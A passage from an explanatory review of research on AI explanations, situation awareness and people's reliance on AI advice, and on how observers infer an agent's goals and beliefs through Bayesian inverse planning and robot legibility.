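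The team then showed recordings from the track to 9 drivers and engineers from Motional, which employed some of the researchers, and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose the most likely reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, before and after seeing the explanations. Afterwards, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others had a more accurate idea of the reason. Because the same people answered twice, some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the scene again. In another online study, 100 participants saw recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Explanations improved their situation awareness in surprising situations and didn't reduce it in unsurprising ones.

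These results support the idea that explanations are most useful when a system behaves unexpectedly. They don't show whether a driver can safely read them while driving, because the online participants weren't driving and the safety driver had an engineer and a researcher in the car. A driver alone in traffic would have to look away from the road to read the percentages, and might miss the event that made them useful.

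### Security alerts and the same three levels

Researchers have also applied the levels to computer security, where analysts receive far more alerts than they can investigate. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ranks alerts by how likely they are to be real attacks. For perception, the software uses the alert itself. For comprehension, it adds the chain of programs, files and network connections that led to the alert, and for projection it adds what happened on the computer afterwards.

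The evaluation measured how well the software ranked alerts in two sets of recorded attacks from a DARPA project, and did not test the framework on people. In one set, adding 40 minutes of later activity improved the average position of the real attacks from 22nd to between 8th and 9th. But the share of real attacks in the top five fell from 75% to 50%, and adding a longer period didn't consistently help. The "projection" came from recordings of this later activity, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it when the alert appeared.

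More information sometimes made the ranking worse, as it did for the Minecraft experts, but the cause can't have been the same. The software may have had trouble with irrelevant activity, whereas a person also has limited time and attention. Karunasingha and colleagues say they did not model human cognitive limits, so their results don't show whether seeing the extra information would help an analyst understand an attack better, make fewer mistakes or have less work to do.

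### What an informed operator may not know

Good situation awareness doesn't require understanding how a neural network computes anything. The Minecraft robot had no network, and a player could predict its next action from a short set of rules. The car with the concept dashboard had one, but most of it remained unexplained. The car based its final choice on the percentages, but they didn't show how the earlier layers had produced them.

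That is often enough for someone deciding whether to take the wheel. But a person can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Before noticing the dashboard reading, a driver who expected the car to stop for the cyclist would have been right every time, and would have answered a projection question about it correctly. The same driver could easily have believed that the planner was avoiding the cyclist, when only the emergency brake was preventing a collision.

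A comprehension question might reveal that mistake, but only if the experimenter knows the correct answer. Paleja and colleagues knew why their robot acted because they had written its rules, and Kenny and colleagues had built a network that had to base its choices on named concepts. With an ordinary neural network, experimenters would have to find out why the car braked before they could use SAGAT to test whether the driver knew.

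## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

Advice about a single decision is easier to study than an automated car. A decision-support system suggests an answer, and a person accepts or rejects it. If experimenters choose cases with known answers, they can score the result without knowing how the system works. MYCIN's developers assumed that doctors would not accept advice without reasons. In several later experiments, people who were given reasons accepted more of the advice, both right and wrong.

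### Trust, reliance and accuracy

**Over-reliance** means accepting wrong advice, **under-reliance** means rejecting right advice, and **appropriate reliance** means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these forms of reliance, and distinguishes reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour that they measure from people's decisions. A nurse may distrust a dosing program but follow it anyway because she has no time to calculate the dose herself. Someone else may trust a program mainly because it tends to agree with him.

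The effect of reliance on accuracy can be calculated. Suppose a program tells a bank clerk whether each signature is genuine or forged, and it is right 80% of the time. Because there are only two options, a clerk who rejects wrong advice is always right. Her accuracy is therefore 0.8 × (the share of right advice she accepts) + 0.2 × (the share of wrong advice she rejects).

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Clerk's accuracy |
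|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.60 + 0.05 = 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 + 0.00 = 80% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.76 + 0.10 = 86% |

A clerk who can't tell right advice from wrong becomes more accurate by accepting more of it, but she can never do better than the program. To do better, she has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice, because right advice is four times as common here.

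An experimenter could therefore find that explanations raised the clerk's accuracy from 65% to 74%, even though they had only made her more likely to follow the program's advice. The bank would have made more correct decisions by leaving them all to the program.

### Explanations that mostly raised acceptance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier research, in which many papers reported that explanations made people more accurate. In every study they listed, the AI was much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than they did with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time without help and 74.6% with it, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

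The team ran its own experiments with 1,626 people, using cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone. But those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did about as well as those who also saw an explanation. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so there was little net change.

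In a pilot study, the team had marked the words in each beer review that counted towards the AI's answer and, for some participants, also the words that counted against it. Participants who saw both over-relied on the AI less, presumably because they were less likely to miss a complaint at the end of a friendly review. The team then tried marking both kinds of words only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

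### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support on two very different tasks. The participants were university science and engineering students, who were paid for each correct answer.

Two of the three studies used RAVEN puzzles, in which the student works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight candidates. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines written by a language model or a heat map of the regions that most affected a neural network's choice. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's choice, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale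 of 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the AI's choice (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

In the second study, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten hard puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. No form of support was significantly better than showing the AI's answer alone, and only the group that saw the probability of each candidate matched the AI's 60%.

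Cohen and colleagues also measured "error recovery", which is how often a student rejected a wrong AI answer and picked the right one from the other seven candidates. Students who read the language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors. Those who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant. Other differences between the groups also weaken the comparison. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network trained on RAVEN puzzles, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group, so the two groups may not have solved the same puzzles.

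The probabilities were more useful when applied through a simple rule than when shown to the students. The rule was to use the AI's answer if its top candidate was more than 10 percentage points more probable than the next, and otherwise to keep the student's. Applied afterwards to the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities, the rule scored 69.5%.

The third study had quite different results. In it, 80 other students each answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

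| What students saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Recovery from AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's own explanations were the only group to do better than the AI. They accepted more of its right answers and also corrected more of its errors, so they weren't simply following its advice more often. They still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Probabilities didn't help, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

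This is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments, but it comes from 20 students answering ten questions each. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, which looks like a copying error. The size of the accuracy difference is therefore better evidence than the statistical significance of the recovery rates.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are a natural way to explain a verbal argument, whereas a student has to translate a verbal explanation of a RAVEN puzzle back into shapes. They add that the studies also used different models and explanations of different quality, so nobody can say which difference mattered. Their instructions to the models may also have mattered, because Claude explained only the answer it chose, while ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every option, which let a student compare the reasoning for its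 choice with the reasoning about the other three.

### When people change their answers

An explanation can only help people who read it, and Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had assumed that their participants would. In their study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades and unpaid tuition. Each person made 15 predictions, and after each one saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Some also saw an explanation of how much each item of data had counted toward the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

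To test whether people were paying attention, the team hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87% of those who saw it missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, so they weren't simply careless. They spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but people don't notice the errors they share with the AI.

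The analysis covered 283 people. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Bar charts and text explanations made people more likely to switch, but not always for good reason. Participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but barely helped them judge whether the advice was right.

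Spillner and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis. The comparison between formats is also limited because the team collected the data in two rounds. In the first round, which covered the conditions with no explanations and with highlighting, the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and then created explanations to fit them. The bar charts and text came from a real model in a later round. The change of system may therefore explain some of the difference in switching.

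### Tutors and neurosurgeons

Most of this research tests novices, as did 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found that expertise can make people reject good advice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public whether a tutor's praise of a pupil was effective. As with the invented bank clerk, participants chose between two options and the AI was right 80% of the time.

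Tutors averaged 71.2% across all the conditions and the other participants 74.7%. The tutors were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they also overrode it more often when it was right. In the sample as a whole, text explanations increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, with no significant effect on accuracy. Tutors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on each case when they saw only the AI's answer and 10.3 seconds when they also saw its reasons.

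Chen and colleagues also had everyone judge some cases without AI, and the results show how easily researchers can overestimate over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, tutors who saw its answer agreed with it in 66.0% of cases. But tutors who saw no answer made the same mistake as the AI in 51.6% of such cases, so most of that agreement would probably have occurred without any advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% after seeing an AI's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. As with the RAVEN puzzles, nearly all the benefit came from the AI's answer. This study is one of only eight, about 16% of those covered,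 that the review rates as having a low risk of bias.

Raees and Papangelis found no consistent effect across the 22 experiments they reviewed, which tested explanations and other ways of improving reliance on AI. They classify seven as having a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. They counted results rather than conducting a meta-analysis, so they don't estimate the average effect size.

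### Making advice cheaper to check

One reply to these results is that people are behaving reasonably and the explanations are at fault. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, summarises an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they might gain by checking it. If checking is tedious and a mistake would do little harm, accepting the advice without checking it can be sensible. On this account, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes the advice easier to check.

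Suppose a tenant asks a program whether she can end her lease early, and the answer is yes. If the answer cites clause 14 of the lease, she can check it by reading that clause. If it comes with a bar chart showing that "length of lease" contributed 0.3, she learns something about the program but has no quicker way to check the answer. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME usually produce scores like this 0.3.

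The LSAT result fits this account because a sentence about why an option doesn't follow from the argument directs the student to something on the page she can check. The RAVEN result fits too, since a student who reads a description of the pattern still has to find it in the shapes. Spillner and colleagues' participants also seem to have saved effort by giving the AI less attention when it agreed with them.

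Bansal and colleagues' results on beer reviews fit this pattern less well. Highlighted words in a short review are about as easy to check as an explanation can be, yet they didn't improve accuracy, probably because people can check whether the highlighted words are positive without checking whether the whole review is. Explanations may need to be easy to check, but they also have to lead people to evidence that would look different if the advice were wrong.

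### Miller's proposal to withhold the recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that explaining it makes this worse because the explanation only gives reasons for the machine's choice. He argues that this approach also takes control away from people, who can't ask for help with their own ideas. He proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people narrow down the options and gives evidence for and against any option they want to consider, without necessarily recommending one.

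Miller's example is a program that helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better than those who fixated on their first idea.

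Miller intends his approach for fairly important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. He concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that the approach probably won't reduce mental effort.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The program measured the weight of each piece of evidence x for a price range h as:

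log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

If 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others are in a good location, a good location is three times as likely for a high-priced house. The weight of a good location is log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". A negative weight counts against "high".

Participants gave a probability for each price range. The researchers evaluated these with the Brier score (lower is better), which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the price fell in that range and 0 if it didn't.

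| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, with evidence for it | 0.29 | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 0.30 | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for and against all three price ranges, no recommendation | 0.27 | 76% | 53% |

The group that saw evidence about every price range did significantly better than the other two groups and took no longer. Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with both right and wrong answers. People became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they could compare the options.

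The benefit may not carry over to a more accurate model. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which made scepticism more useful than usual. Compared with giving a recommendation, Miller's format lowered agreement with the model by about 7 percentage points when it was right and 21 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, they would lose about 5 correct answers in every 100 and gain at most 4. They might be less sceptical of a better model, but the experiment can't show that.

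People also followed the evidence when it was misleading. For one house, the right answer was "high", but all the evidence favoured "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". In a smaller follow-up study, every participant who saw this evidence chose "medium".

Kornowicz's own experiment had less favourable results. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. The advice came from a simple statistical model, and the evidence on each side came from SHAP scores, shown as bar charts and text. In the group that tested Miller's proposal, participants had to click to see this evidence.

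That group had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without any AI and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the format did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. Participants also took about ten seconds longer per case than those who saw only a recommendation. Only 57 of the 91 looked at the evidence on both sides every time, a lack of engagement that Miller had worried about.

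Hiding the evidence behind buttons can't fully explain the different results, because another of Kornowicz's groups saw all the evidence immediately, as Le and colleagues' participants had, and scored 0.19, still no better than the group with only a recommendation. The 20 facts may have been harder to weigh than the six that Le and colleagues used. Kornowicz's model was also not much better than his unaided participants, so its advice could help them less. Miller expects his approach to work for experts making important decisions, but neither experiment studied such experts.

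Showing evidence about several options looks more promising than withholding the answer. The LSAT students saw both the AI's recommendation and its comments on every option, and did better than the AI. But in Bansal and colleagues' pilot, marking the words that supported each side led to worse overall results than marking only the words that supported the AI's answer, although it reduced over-reliance.

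How faithfully an explanation described the model doesn't account for whether it helped. Kornowicz's SHAP scores described a simple model with few hidden workings, and they made no measurable difference. ChatGPT-5's comments on the LSAT options did help, although Cohen and colleagues did not test whether the comments described how the model had reached its answer. A student can check a comment about an argument against the argument itself, so the comment may help her find the right answer even if the model chose its answer for another reason.

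## How people infer an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions

People who take advice from a program get an answer and often some reasons, but the pedestrian at the kerb has only the car's movements to go on. People can infer goals from much less. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the researchers had shifted slightly between exposures. They told the students only to write down what happened.

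One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she eventually called the large triangle "he". Everyone else saw living things, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen students wrote a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes with one of them.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and they largely agreed about what the people were like. Thirty-five described the large triangle as "aggressive", "mean", a "bully" or something similar, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house to escape the fight or the large triangle. Heider and Simmel traced such judgements to particular movements. For example, viewers took the small triangle and the disc for allies because they often moved together. When 44 other students watched the film in reverse, all but two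 still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

The shapes were cardboard and had no goals, so the students' judgements about what they wanted couldn't be right or wrong. But those judgements varied systematically with the shapes' movements, and psychologists have since tried to work out the rule connecting the two.

### Planning in reverse

In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed that people understand actions by reversing a model of rational choice, and so treated theory of mind as a kind of statistical inference. Planning goes from a goal to actions, so working back from observed actions to the goal is known as inverse planning.

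The observer first needs to know how likely each action would be if the agent had a particular goal. The usual assumption is that agents tend to choose actions that serve their goal well, but not every time:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value is what the agent can expect to gain minus the effort, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0. The agent chooses at random when β is 0, picks the better action 62% of the time when β is 0.5, and picks it 95% of the time when β is 3.

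Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities around:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

In an invented example, a pedestrian thinks a car is equally likely to let her cross or to try to get past first. The car slows a little, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8 if it is letting her cross and 0.3 if it isn't. The probability that it is letting her cross is now (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.73. If the car slows again, with the same two probabilities as before, the probability that it is letting her cross rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.88.

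Goals alone don't explain every action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But if he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may have known it was closed and come to use the drop box. An observer has to infer his desires and beliefs together, because his action depends on the combination of the two.

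Their model therefore adds two assumptions to efficient planning. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, though it may occasionally miss something, and it revises its beliefs rationally in the light of what it sees. For a single action, the observer's inference becomes:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

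From left to right, the terms on the second side cover planning, learning, seeing, and what the observer thought likely beforehand.

### The food-truck experiments

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested this model with short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. In the main example, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and eats at the Korean one.

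Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although it never appears in the animation. A rule such as "people want what they walk towards" would not lead to this conclusion.

The 16 participants watched 78 animations, which differed in the trucks present, the shape of the buildings, the starting point and the route. After each one, they rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

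In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online had to infer the locations of three food carts from the student's route. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. On one route, he looked at the north spot, walked until he could see the west spot, then went back and ate at the north one. Participants overwhelmingly decided that B was in the north and A in the west. If A had been in the north, he would either have eaten there at once or found it closed and had no reason to come back. Turning back after seeing the west spot makes sense if A was there but closed. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees a car brake beside a parked van may guess that someone is about to step out from behind it.

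Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones. The figures in the table are correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Assumption | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The agent sees, updates its beliefs and plans efficiently | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | The agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
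| No cost | Walking takes no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | Ratings follow directly from movement towards or away from each place | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the motion cues predicted belief ratings about as well without representing any mental states. Baker and colleagues reply that the cues' predictions fell into two clusters and missed the differences within each cluster, and that the cues predicted desires poorly. They also had to fit ten weights for the cues in the first experiment and 48 in the second. These are fair points, and the cart experiment supports them, but the belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about planning.

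The match between the model's predictions and people's desire ratings also rests on less evidence than 73 animations might suggest (the team left out five of the 78). The animations fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Desire ratings differed between types but hardly at all within them, and after controlling for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.07). The model therefore captured how desire ratings differed between types, while for beliefs it also predicted some of the variation within a type.

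The 2011 paper reported similar correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Its participants appear to be the same 16 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### What a good fit is about

The student in the animations was a small shape on a grid, and the researchers generated his routes by combining starting points, buildings and paths. He had no mind, and so no favourite truck that anyone could infer correctly. The correlation of 0.91 therefore measures how closely the model's judgments match those of the people watching, not how accurate either were.

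The same is true if the agent is a machine. If inverse planning perfectly predicted what pedestrians think a car is trying to do, it would explain only the pedestrians' thinking. The car might contain a planner with explicit goals, a network trained to imitate human drivers, or an emergency brake that responds to anything close. Any of these could make the car slow down in the same way, and a pedestrian taking the intentional stance would make the same inference each time. Finding out which one the car contains would require examining its internals, as researchers did with Claude when they swapped "Texas" for "California" inside the model.

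The model's fit also does not show how people arrive at their judgements. Baker and colleagues say their model describes what people infer from the evidence, and that people may reach that inference by a shortcut, such as first guessing what the student wants and then asking what he must have believed.

### Robots that make their goals obvious

An engineer can use a model of the observer to choose a robot's movements so that people draw the right conclusion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. **Predictable** motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the robot's goal, while **legible** motion lets her work out the goal quickly.

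When a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, the most predictable path goes straight to the cup, but for most of the way it looks much like a path to the other cup. If the robot's path curves away from the other cup, the movement is less expected, but an observer can infer the goal sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, so predictability falls as a path's cost C rises:

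Predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

For C they used the squared speed of the movement, added up over the whole path, which favours smooth, direct reaching. For legibility, they first calculate what the observer would infer at each moment. The probability of a goal G, given the path so far, is proportional to:

P(G) × exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G])

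The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of the route if G is the goal. Suppose cost is just distance and both cups are 10 units from the start. The hand has moved 4 units and is now 6 from the green cup and 9 from the red one. The extra cost is 0 for the green cup and 3 for the red cup. If both cups were equally likely at first, the probability that the green cup is the goal is now 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95.

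Legibility is the average of this probability for the true goal G* over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

For example, the weight f(t) can be the time remaining. A program that searches for the path with the highest score will exaggerate the movement away from the other cup. Animators exaggerate movement for the same purpose, but nobody had programmed the robot to do so.

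The first user study involved 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human with the head cropped out. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. On average, the predictable path scored 0.8 points higher than the legible path on a seven-point scale, most clearly for the dot. The paper reports the same result for the human, but it gives a significance level of 0.28, which would not support that result and may be a misprint. For HERB, the legible path matched expectations at least as well as the predictable one, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

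When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object to avoid knocking it over, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. A robot can't take the path that every observer expects if each expects a different one.

Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

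A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. The formula includes only the goals on its list, so even a very wide swing to the right counts as evidence for the cup on the right. A person might instead decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) proposes a limit on how unpredictable the path may become. In tests with users, legibility improved within this limit, but people became less confident that they knew the robot's intent when the motion went beyond it.

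All these participants watched videos, but in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the ingredients of the same colour. The robot used three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. Legible motion led to the smoothest collaboration and functional motion to the worst. Functional motion did so badly partly because the researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible one. That choice doesn't affect the comparison between legible and predictable motion.

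Participants also said the legible motion was more predictable, contrary to the definitions. They seem to have found it easy to work with and concluded that they had expected it. In a follow-up study, people who didn't have to infer the robot's goal rated the predictable motion as more predictable.

When the robot used functional motion, some participants thought it was searching for something or trying to deceive them. This inference was reasonable given what they saw, but it was wrong. The software had built the path by trying random arm positions and joining up those that avoided a collision. It had no model of the participants, so it could not have been trying to deceive them.

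### When the agent plans badly

The main objection to inverse planning is that real agents are often poor planners. People forget things, overlook the better route and use up a key on the wrong door. The β in the formula allows for occasional lapses, but it treats them as random and serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones. Someone who consistently fails to think ahead makes systematic mistakes, and an observer who assumes good planning may attribute the wrong goal to them.

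The 2017 analysis of the food-truck data left out five animations in which the student took the long way around a building, although a shorter way would have been better whatever he wanted or believed. The 2011 analysis had included such cases, and they accounted for most of the model's largest errors. People still rated the student's desires and beliefs, so they must have had some way of interpreting a bad route.

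Baker and colleagues have a partial answer to the objection that people don't always act rationally. Their theory is about observers, who may expect others to be rational even when they aren't. If so, a person who plans poorly doesn't contradict the theory, and observers' surprise at irrational behaviour gives it some support. This defence works for a psychologist but doesn't help an engineer whose robot has to find out what a real person wants, since the robot would make the same mistake as the observer.

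A different approach is to build the agent's limits into the model. In a 2020 model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the agent searches only part of the way to its goal, acts on the unfinished plan, and then plans again. An observer using such a model can recognise that someone who wasted her only key on the wrong door was trying to reach the treasure behind the other one. A 2021 model by Alanqary and colleagues also allows for agents who confuse one goal with another or make mistakes while carrying out a good plan.

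The more kinds of mistake an observer's model allows for, the more goals fit any given action, and the less she can learn from it. If β is 0, the agent acts at random, and the pedestrian learns nothing about its goals however long she watches. Models of bounded planners avoid this problem only if the planner's limits are specific enough to make some mistakes much more likely than others.

### Which beliefs people mention

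An observer who has worked out what an agent believes still has to choose which beliefs to mention when explaining the agent's actions. The student who walked around the building believed that the Mexican truck might be in the far spot. He also believed that he was on campus and that trucks sell food, but nobody would mention those beliefs to explain his route.

To study such choices, researchers first had to connect the model to ordinary sentences. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) took a step towards this by using inferences of the kind described above to interpret statements about belief. It treats "she thinks the key is in box 1" as true if the probability she gives that possibility is above a certain threshold.

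Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, then asked which true-sounding statements people prefer. In their experiment, 41 people watched a player in a puzzle game look for keys hidden in boxes, which would unlock the way to a treasure chest. After each scene they ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. (The paper gives the number of scenes as 18 in one place and 21 in another.) The researchers calculated three qualities for every statement:

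- **Accuracy:** how probable it is that the player holds the belief, given everything she has done.
- **Informativity:** how much the statement would tell a listener who can see the scene but has drawn no conclusions from the player's actions.
- **Causal relevance:** whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether having it would have been enough to produce what she did.

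Suppose the player walks to box 1. The statement "She thinks there is a blue key in box 1" has high causal relevance. "She believes box 2 is empty" may be almost certainly true, but if she has just looked inside box 2, it has no causal relevance under this measure, because looking made that belief inevitable.

Causal relevance had a correlation of 0.81 with people's average rankings, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, but adding them to causal relevance raised its correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82. This fits Miller's observation that people want one or two causes picked out from many.

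The researchers chose only plausible statements, so accuracy could have little effect on the rankings. The low figure for accuracy therefore doesn't mean that people are happy to attribute false beliefs. The researchers also fitted the weights to the same rankings they were predicting, so the correlations are probably somewhat too high. Informative, accurate statements are often causally relevant too, so many of the scenes couldn't distinguish between the two accounts.

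Some of the remaining errors arose because the model assumed that the player plans well. In one scene, the player walked past a nearer box to a farther one. The model gave a low score to the statement that she thought the key was in one of the two boxes, since a rational player would have checked the nearer box first. The participants ranked the statement higher, perhaps because they could imagine someone starting with the farther box.

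### Letting a language model build the model

In all this work, researchers decided in advance what the agent could want and believe, which is practical in a scenario with three trucks but not in ordinary life. Researchers can instead ask a language model directly what a person in a story thinks, but language models have made systematic errors on complicated cases. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches.

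AutoToM uses a language model to read the story, propose a few possible goals or beliefs, and estimate the separate probabilities, such as how likely an action would be under each goal. It then combines them with Bayes' rule. It also decides which mental states to consider, using the score:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

Entropy measures the uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. In the pedestrian example, it falls from 0.59 after one step to 0.37 after two. The program starts with the latest moment in the story and a small set of mental variables. It adds another variable, such as a belief as well as a goal, if that raises the score, and goes back to an earlier moment if the score is still too low.

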